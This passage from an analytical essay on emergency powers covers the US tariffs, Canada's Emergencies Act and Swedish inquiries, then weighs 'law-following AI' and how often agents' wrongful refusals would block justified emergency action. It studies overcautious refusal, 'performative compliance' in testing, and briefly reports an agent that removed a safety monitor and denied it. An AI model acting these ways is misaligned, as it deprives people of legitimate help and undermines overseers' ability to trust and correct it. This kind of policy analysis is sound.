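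The replacement tariffs were weaker, because section 122 allows tariffs of only up to 15%, for up to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Some of Trump's earlier tariffs were far higher and had no end date. Still, if section 122 covers the new tariffs, it could have covered similar ones a year earlier, and the government could have used the 150 days to ask Congress for higher or longer-lasting tariffs.

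Whether there was any emergency is disputed. The United States has run a trade deficit every year since 1976, so it is hard to describe the deficit as a sudden danger. Trump argued that decades of deficits had weakened American manufacturing enough to threaten national defence. Drug trafficking kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, but it is far from clear that tariffs reduce it. The Court based its decision on the wording of the statute, so it did not need to decide whether either emergency was real.

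Someone who thinks there was no emergency should leave the case out of the count. Including it as an emergency that the government could have handled lawfully would understate how often emergencies make illegality unavoidable. The case is better evidence of how quickly a government can find another statute to rely on after a court rules one out.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

In early 2022 protesters against pandemic restrictions parked hundreds of vehicles in the centre of Ottawa, and others blocked several border crossings. On 14 February Canada's government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which no government had used before. The government banned certain gatherings and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in the protests. It ended the emergency nine days later.

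No court blocked these measures while they were in force, so nobody could observe what would have happened without them. The case is still useful because the act applies only to a national emergency that "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada", which is close to the condition that no lawful substitute was available. The government must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the emergency arises from a threat to national security, which in this case meant serious violence for a political purpose.

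The act requires an inquiry after each use. Justice Paul Rouleau led this one, the Public Order Emergency Commission (2023), which examined more than 85,000 documents and heard 76 witnesses. He concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the act's "very high threshold". Golden West, a Canadian broadcaster, reported that he reached this conclusion "with reluctance" and thought better policing and more cooperation between governments could have prevented the situation. In remarks quoted in CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023), he said he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree with him.

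In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed and held that the declaration was unlawful. As Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024) explains, he relied heavily on the fact that, outside Ottawa, provinces were dealing with the protests through arrests, injunctions and other ordinary powers. Police had reopened the busiest blocked crossing, the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit, the day before the declaration.

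The Federal Court of Appeal upheld Mosley's decision in January 2026. It noted that Canada's intelligence service had found no threat to national security as the law defines it. A senior official asked for another assessment on the day of the declaration, but the government went ahead before anyone had prepared one. The final memo to the prime minister argued that the unrest met the definition, but said this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

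The government told the Court of Appeal that nobody had identified an existing law that could have ended the crisis. It said that the criminal law on riots helps police break up gatherings but not prevent new ones, and that the Ottawa police were overwhelmed. According to the court's own summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government did not show that existing laws could not resolve the situation. That finding concerns the government's burden of proof, so existing laws may still have been inadequate.

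Other evidence suggests that existing laws would probably have been enough. Hours before the declaration, the head of the national police wrote in an email that the police had not yet used all the tools they already had. Ontario had declared its own emergency three days earlier. Parliament was also sitting and could have granted new powers if the police needed them. The House of Commons approved the declaration a week after it was made, so it could probably have passed a short statute in about the same time. The Emergencies Act may have made clearing Ottawa quicker and easier, but that does not show that nothing else would have worked.

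### Why the commission and the courts disagreed

Rouleau and the judges mostly agreed about what had happened in Ottawa but disagreed more about what the act required. Rouleau thought that words such as "threat" and "serious" left room for reasonable disagreement. The Court of Appeal held that Parliament had deliberately borrowed a narrow definition from the law on the intelligence service. It read "serious violence" against people to mean at least bodily harm, and it did not accept that economic losses from the blockades were serious violence against property.

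The court also stressed that a commission examines the circumstances of an emergency, while a court decides whether the government acted lawfully. *Rouleau's Overreach* argues that Rouleau should not have ruled on the legal threshold at all. It notes that critics accused the government of choosing the judge in its own case, and calls the accusation unfair but avoidable.

The Supreme Court of Canada may settle the disagreement. Its *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) records that the court agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal. The parties will file arguments until May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date. If it rules for the government, the declaration will count as an ordinary use of a standing power. The declaration would have been almost impossible to challenge under the War Measures Act, which the Emergencies Act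 replaced, because the government's own proclamation was conclusive evidence that an emergency existed.

Marika Ericson writes in *Judging Emergencies in the Aftermath* (2025) that the Swedish government decides what a commission may examine, and that the aim is usually to improve the system rather than to hold anyone accountable. A commission with that task may never ask whether officials broke the law.

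Her main example is the hunt for foreign submarines off the Swedish coast in 1982. The navy relied on a new ordinance on the use of force that had not yet come into effect, on the view that it reflected customary practice. A commission's 1983 report on the operation recommended improvements to the ordinance but identified no clear wrongdoing. A researcher looking for extralegal acts in the report would probably find none, although the navy's legal authority was at least open to question.

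Commissions can also disagree about basic facts. The 1983 commission, drawn from politics, concluded that the submarines came mainly from the Soviet side. In 1995 a second commission, mostly academics, found that the evidence was not enough to determine their nationality. By then the armed forces had admitted that some sounds they had attributed to submarines came from swimming mink. Ericson observes that the two commissions were equally sure of their conclusions, and suggests that both may have taken the political assumptions of their time for granted.

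Swedish inquiries have repeatedly rejected necessity as a legal basis for government action, although a parliamentary committee accepted it for some individual decisions in the 1970s. Ericson thinks officials will still use it as a last resort, because the constitution has no general rules for peacetime emergencies. She also notes that Sweden's parliament can legislate faster than usual, as it did after the 2004 tsunami and during the pandemic, so officials may seldom need that last resort.

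### Hindsight and deference

Mosley ended his judgment by admitting that he might have supported the declaration if he had been in the cabinet at the time, and that he now had hindsight and a fuller record. The government has emphasized these remarks. The Court of Appeal replied that a judge's sympathy for ministers doesn't make their decision reasonable, because reasonableness depends on the law and the facts before them when they decided. In its appeal to the Supreme Court, the government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026).

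Hindsight is a problem when judging whether officials acted reasonably, but it helps identify which lawful options would have worked. If an investigator later discovers a statute whose powers would have ended a blockade, the discovery is good evidence that a lawful option existed. But if no competent lawyer could have found the statute in time, it is weaker evidence that officials could have avoided breaking the law.

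Judges often avoid the factual question of whether a measure was needed. The Danish legal scholar Jens Elo Rytter, in the Nordic Journal of European Law (2025), argues that courts should be especially cautious about second-guessing the executive on whether an emergency exists and which measures are necessary, because the stakes are high, time is short and the executive usually has more expertise. He thinks they can be stricter about procedure, discrimination and other questions that are more legal than factual, and finds that European courts more or less follow this pattern. A ruling in the government's favour is therefore weak evidence that a measure was needed, and a ruling against it may not settle the question either, since the judges in the moratorium and tariff cases mainly decided what a statute meant.

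### Which measures courts block

Courts may block mainly the measures that are safe to block. *Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026) describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when common-law courts review declarations of emergency. If judges intervene only when they doubt the danger, we should expect little harm to follow when they block a measure, even if many of the measures they leave alone were necessary.

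Suppose governments take 100 illegal emergency measures, of which 10 are necessary. If courts block 45 of the 90 unnecessary measures but only one of the 10 necessary ones, then one of the 46 blocked measures, or about 2%, is necessary, compared with 10% of all the measures. Someone who studied only the blocked measures would underestimate the share that were necessary by a factor of almost five.

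Justice Kavanaugh left the federal eviction moratorium in place, although he considered it illegal, because he thought ending it at once would do harm. Two months later, when more rental aid had gone out, he voted to block its successor. Courts in New Zealand and Spain ruled too late to stop the measures they found unlawful. In 1861, Lincoln ignored the chief justice's ruling that he could not suspend habeas corpus.

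Most blocked measures also have no control case. Nobody can observe the summer of 1952 with the steel mills still under government control, or the autumn of 2021 with the federal eviction ban still in force. Comparing places can help a little. Police cleared the Ambassador Bridge without the Emergencies Act, which suggests they could have cleared Ottawa without it too. But the Ottawa protest was larger and had lasted longer, and Ottawa's police force was functioning less well.

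The time that courts need further limits which measures they can block.

| Measure | Time from the order to the ruling | Still in force at the ruling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steel seizure | 55 days | Yes |
| August 2021 eviction ban | 23 days | Yes |
| Tariffs | About a year | Yes |
| Canada's emergency declaration | Almost two years | No |

Even the quickest of these rulings took more than three weeks, although a court can sometimes issue a temporary order within hours. The measures that courts stopped were all meant to last weeks or longer, usually long enough for a government to seek a statute. If an official breaks the law to evacuate a hospital two hours before a flood, the rescue will be over before a judge can hear the case.

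## What the frequency means for AI systems that must follow the law

A court usually stops an illegal order weeks after officials have begun to carry it out. An AI agent that refuses the order can stop it before anything happens. If the order is an abuse of power, the refusal protects people better than a lawsuit would. But if the order is the only way to empty a hospital before a flood, the refusal will cause deaths before a judge can reverse it.

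### What a law-following agent would refuse

The proposal for law-following AI concerns agents that can do whatever a human expert can do with a computer. O'Keefe and colleagues want these agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. An agent would refuse illegal orders, and would also refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. If a mayor asked it to find forty boats by noon, it could hire them or draft a requisition order for her to sign, but it could not break into the marina's computer and unlock the moorings.

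The agent would not necessarily have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about whether agents obey the Constitution and laws against murder than whether they obey laws against jaywalking, and they think that binding agents to every law may be too burdensome. The choice of laws affects how often an agent would obstruct an emergency response. An agent bound by procurement rules might refuse to hire boats without thirty days of competitive bidding, while one bound only by constitutional and criminal law would start calling boat owners.

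O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open how strictly an AI agent must follow the laws that bind it. They ask when it should be able to take an action that it predicts may be unlawful, and answer "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. Their main reasons are that it can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Neither reason is about emergencies, so they do not settle whether an agent may take boats without permission when a flood is two hours away and the phone lines are down.

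### Why government uses come first

The risk of prison gives a soldier a selfish reason to refuse an illegal order, but an AI agent has no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that an agent built only for loyalty would break the law whenever this helped its principal and the principal was unlikely to suffer for it. Lawsuits are a weak remedy against governments even now, since officials often have immunity and the state often pays their damages.

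In one example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note so that the pharmacist withholds the medicine protecting the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. He also could not sue the medical staff it had deceived, and in a state with strong immunity he could not sue the state either.

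A leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI systems that obey any order would remove that obstacle.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, insist on law-following only for AI agents that exercise a government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They suggest that Congress could limit funding to agents that the government has shown to follow the law. They take no firm position on private users and see little need for the requirement in harmless government work, such as designing leaflets for national parks.

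This narrower version would not apply to much emergency work, such as running pumps, arranging evacuations and moving hospital supplies. It would apply to detention and surveillance, where officials' claims of necessity are usually the most disputed. Limiting the rule to coercive powers would therefore avoid much of the harm it would do in floods and epidemics while keeping much of its benefit.

### Criticisms of the proposal

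*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars at Cambridge in August 2025. The participants generally thought law-following AI was worth pursuing, but spent much of their time looking for weaknesses in the idea.

Some have compared law-following AI to perfect enforcement, which people tend to resent even for laws they support, such as speed limits. Automatic compliance can also give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. Emergency work probably depends on a lot of tolerated rule-breaking, such as a clerk accepting an unsigned form or a shelter taking in more people than its permit allows. Histories of emergencies rarely mention these breaches because nobody complains about them. A very strict AI system would refuse to break even these rules, so it could run out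 of lawful options more often than the famous cases suggest.

The scholars also asked whether an agent should be a textualist, who follows the wording of a law, or a purposivist, who follows its aim. If asked to help with Roosevelt's bank holiday, a textualist agent could have agreed or refused, depending on how it read the wording of the statute he cited. A purposivist agent might have refused because Congress had written the statute for wartime. The agent's designer has to choose a method before the emergency, and that choice would then apply to every decision the agent makes.

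Another worry was that treating agents as having legal duties could draw attention away from the companies that make them. If an agent wrongly refused to open a floodgate, the city, the supplier and the developer could each blame the others or the agent. Other participants thought it unworkable to give agents duties without any rights, such as a right to appeal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues accept this point, though they expect that agents would need far fewer rights than people.

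The criticism most relevant to emergencies is that AI systems may mistakenly refuse lawful orders. An autonomous weapon that is too permissive will kill civilians, but one that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target may leave the soldiers who rely on it exposed. An agent that dispatches rescue boats can likewise harm people by obeying an illegal order or by refusing a lawful one it mistakes for illegal.

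Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can reliably build law-following agents. An agent might obey the law during testing and behave differently later, which she calls "performative compliance". She also sees a dilemma in defining obedience, because an agent trained on the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one trained on its spirit has to make the disputed moral judgments that the proposal was supposed to avoid. Her first objection mainly threatens the benefits of law-following AI, since an agent that only pretends to follow the law may still help with a coup. The second also affects the drawbacks, because an agent fixed on the letter of the law could miss a sensible emergency reading of an old statute.

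### What developers' own rules require

AI companies already publish some rules about legality. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how it wants its models to behave in its Model Spec. The strongest rules are at the "root" level, and neither users nor businesses building on the models can override them. In the October 2025 version, root rules are mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could violate laws (OpenAI, 2025). If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. Inaction is a sensible default for a chatbot, but it is riskier for an agent that controls pumps during a flood.

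OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The new description of root rules puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws", which he thinks is a change for the worse. Under the new version, models should also support human attempts to correct them or shut them down. An agent that followed it should therefore refuse to seize the boats itself, but it should not resist if the mayor switched it off and sent people instead.

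Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. There, the company asks Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself makes the request. The January 2026 version bases legitimacy partly on whether people gain power through a fair process, remain accountable to courts and elections, and act openly. It treats the rule of law as one of many things to weigh.

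As written, Anthropic's approach gives a model more room than a flat prohibition on lawbreaking would to help a mayor who openly breaks a property law to save patients. It also gives the model grounds to refuse to help with a seizure of power that is technically legal. OpenAI's document also has some rules that apply regardless of the law, such as its ban on any use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

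Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the update, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

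### How much justified action the rule would block

Let q be the share of justified emergency actions that have no lawful route in time. Let e be the share of the other justified actions, the ones that can be done lawfully, that the AI wrongly refuses. If the AI also refuses everything that really is illegal, then:

share blocked = q + (1 − q)e

Suppose that q is 2% and e is 5%. All inputs in this section are illustrative. Out of 1,000 justified actions, 20 have no lawful route, and the AI refuses them all. It also mistakenly refuses 49 of the 980 that do have one. In total it refuses 69 actions, or 6.9%, and 4.9 percentage points of that come from misjudging the law.

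Bjørnskov and colleagues found that 13.5% of emergencies were unlawful. That rate would be a poor value for q because it includes avoidable violations and because a single emergency can involve thousands of official actions, most of them lawful even if one is not.

The result changes a great deal if the actions with no lawful route are also the most important ones. Suppose each of those 20 actions is worth 50 units and each of the other 980 is worth one, for a total of 1,980. The AI blocks all 1,000 units from the 20 actions and 49 from the rest, which is 1,049 units, or about 53% of the value.

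| q | e | Share of actions blocked | Share of value blocked, if no-route actions matter fifty times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 5.2% | 14% |
| 2% | 1% | 3.0% | 51% |
| 2% | 5% | 6.9% | 53% |
| 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 86% |

If q is 2%, better legal judgment that cut e from 5% to 1% would more than halve the number of blocked actions. But if each action with no lawful route matters fifty times as much as each of the others, the share of value blocked would fall only from 53% to 51%. Even a much smaller difference in stakes is enough for the actions with no lawful route to make up most of the blocked value. With e at 5%, they do so once each matters about two and a half times as much as the others.

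A factor of fifty may be too high, because obeying the law loses only the difference in benefit between the illegal action and the best lawful one. If lawful measures could have achieved half the benefit in each of the 20 cases, the loss would fall from 53% to about 28%. The factor could also be too low, since an invasion or a nuclear attack could leave a government with no lawful way to respond and put millions of lives at risk.

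### Measuring wrongful refusals

Language models have become much better at answering legal questions. In 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did not get above a B in law school exams, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, but by spring 2025 the company's o3 model had earned several A+ grades. On LegalBench, a leading test of legal AI, GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. These models are all more than a year old, and current ones are probably better. In a study described in the proceedings, models judged negligence much as human jurors do, with both giving more weight to how common a precaution was than to whether it was worth its cost.

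None of these results measures e. Students earn marks on a law exam for setting out the arguments on each side, but an agent has to act or refuse. An agent could also understand the law perfectly and still refuse a lawful order because its training made it wary of anything that resembles a crime.

Average scores could be misleading even on a test of refusals. Suppose that 30% of lawful emergency actions depend on a waiver, a necessity doctrine or an unusual reading of a statute. If an agent wrongly refuses 15% of these and 1% of the routine ones, its overall rate of wrongful refusals, e, is about 5%. A test with only routine cases would give an estimate of 1%.

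A better test would use pairs of situations that look alike but differ in law. For example, a hospital might ask an agent to put a doctor from another state on tonight's rota after the federal government has waived the licensing requirement it attaches to payment. In one version, the hospital's state has also suspended its own licensing law, so the agent should help. In the other, the state has not, so the agent should refuse and tell the hospital whom to ask. Testers would have to count wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance separately, because an agent that agreed to everything would have no wrongful refusals. They would also need different tests for different countries, because legal standards seldom carry over between jurisdictions.

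Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark that would measure legal competence and catch agents that break the law only in some contexts. It would help check whether an agent follows the law, but it would measure e only if it also included unusual but lawful orders.

AI agents may also be more likely than people to all make the same mistake at once. If a hundred human officials each have a 5% chance of misreading a waiver, about 95 of them will get it right, and the others can ask a colleague. If a hundred agencies use the same model, it may misread the waiver at all of them on the same night. An average e of 5% could therefore mean that nearly every emergency goes smoothly and an occasional one goes very badly.

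### When people can act instead

The formula treats every refusal as a complete loss, which is too pessimistic when people can still do the work. If an agent refuses to requisition the boats, the mayor can call the barracks herself. She can also ask a lawyer whether the agent has misread the law, which might reverse a mistaken refusal but wouldn't help if the law does forbid the action.

People will often have more time to step in after a mistaken refusal than when there is no lawful route, so they should be able to carry out more of the mistakenly refused actions. Suppose they can do so for nine tenths of the 49 actions that the AI wrongly refuses and half of the 20 that have no lawful route. About 15 of the 1,000 actions then remain undone, instead of 69. If each action with no lawful route matters fifty times as much as each of the others, the loss falls from 53% of the total value to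 about 25%, nearly all of it from the 10 remaining actions with no lawful route.

When an AI agent refuses to break the law, how much people can do without it depends on how far the government relies on AI. Soldiers can cut a chain at a marina, but few cities could quickly replace agents that ran their drawbridges, rescue drones, payments and radio network. A city can prepare by keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them, or by building in an emergency override. It also matters how broadly the agent refuses. If it declines to take the boats but still gives the mayor a flood map, she only has to find someone else to take them. She is much worse off if it also withholds the map because it treats providing it as assistance with a crime.

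There is also an argument for leaving illegal acts to people. Under Gross's proposal, the risk of punishment discourages officials from breaking the law unless the need is great. An AI agent has no career, savings or liberty to lose, so this risk would not restrain it. A mayor who has to order people to cut the chains still bears that risk.

### Who settles doubtful law

An agent also needs a way to handle unclear law, and in an emergency it needs an answer quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest it could predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore illegitimate ways of winning a case, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence, because these have no bearing on whether an action is legal. American federal judges already do something similar when they predict how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law.

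Predicting how a court will rule helps least in close cases. Spain's Constitutional Court divided six to five over the 2020 lockdown, so even an excellent forecaster might have put the chance of illegality near 50%. Whether an agent helped would then depend on how much legal risk it could accept. An agent that refused whenever the risk exceeded 10% would have refused to help with the Spanish lockdown, and might have refused to send soldiers into flooded Hamburg in 1962. An agent with a limit of 50% would probably have helped in Hamburg, but it would also take part in more actions that courts later found illegal.

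The government's own lawyers could settle such questions within hours. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse to follow these interpretations. If agents had to follow them, the rule would give little protection in a case like the 2001 surveillance programme, which government lawyers argued was lawful.

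Judges are more independent, but they usually take much longer. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, which would magnify one person's mistakes or unusual opinions. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. For emergencies, the panel would have to be on call at night and able to give a provisional answer by telephone.

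A legislature can also decide in advance what should happen when the law is in doubt. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, for example, an agent that found a rule unclear could draft a regulation duplicating it for a minister to sign, instead of refusing to act.

### Illegal acts that nobody needed

The same refusals would also block illegal acts that were avoidable or unjustified. If breaking the law was unavoidable in a fifth of the 115 unlawful emergencies in Bjørnskov and colleagues' dataset, all the illegality in the other 92 was needless. Agents that refused to take part would have hindered both the necessary and the needless illegal acts.

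A refusal does the least harm when the agent explains it and a lawful route is open. An agent asked to write New Zealand's stay-at-home announcements in March 2020 could have pointed out that no order required people to comply. The director-general of health could then have signed one the same day. An agent asked to write to Danish farmers with healthy mink could have refused to tell them they had to kill their animals. The government would then have had to offer the farmers money or wait for a statute.

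Agents that can search a country's laws in seconds would also help officials who don't know their own powers, like the mayor who had never read the civil-protection act. This should make avoidable lawbreaking rarer. It could even lower q, since some officials lack a lawful route only because they can't find the right power, draft the order and reach someone entitled to sign it in time. Faster paperwork would not help if the phone lines were down or only a vote in parliament could authorise the action.

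A law-following agent could refuse to act on a false claim of emergency only if the law sets a standard that the claim can fail. In Canada in 2022, an agent could have compared the legal definition of a threat to national security with the intelligence service's finding that no such threat existed. The American National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, so an agent would have had little basis for rejecting a president's declaration, even one the president had said he didn't need to make.

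Any comparison of the rule's harms and benefits should weight each case by its stakes. A few emergencies in which the necessary action is illegal could account for most of the harm the rule does, and a few refusals could account for most of the harm it prevents. An agent that refused to arrest opposition legislators on the night of a coup might do more good than thousands of mistaken refusals did harm. Nobody knows how often either situation would arise.

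### Abuse that the law allows

A rule against illegal action does not prevent abuses that are legal. After Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan used emergency decrees to dismiss public employees by name. AI agents that followed the law in Turkish ministries would probably have processed those dismissals, unless they had concluded that the decrees violated the constitution. A rule against helping people take power illegitimately might have stopped the agents, but it would have required them to make a political judgment about their own government.

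Legislatures might also change their emergency laws because of such agents. Peel could leave the Bank Charter Act without an emergency exception because he expected officials to break it if necessary. If law-following agents did most of a government's work, its legislature could not rely on this and would have more reason to write exceptions in advance. A narrow exception, like the 1928 act that let the Treasury approve a higher limit on banknotes, would lower q without giving anyone much new power. A nervous legislature might instead let ministers take any measure they consider necessary. That would bring q close to zero, but the agents would carry out almost any order a minister gave them.
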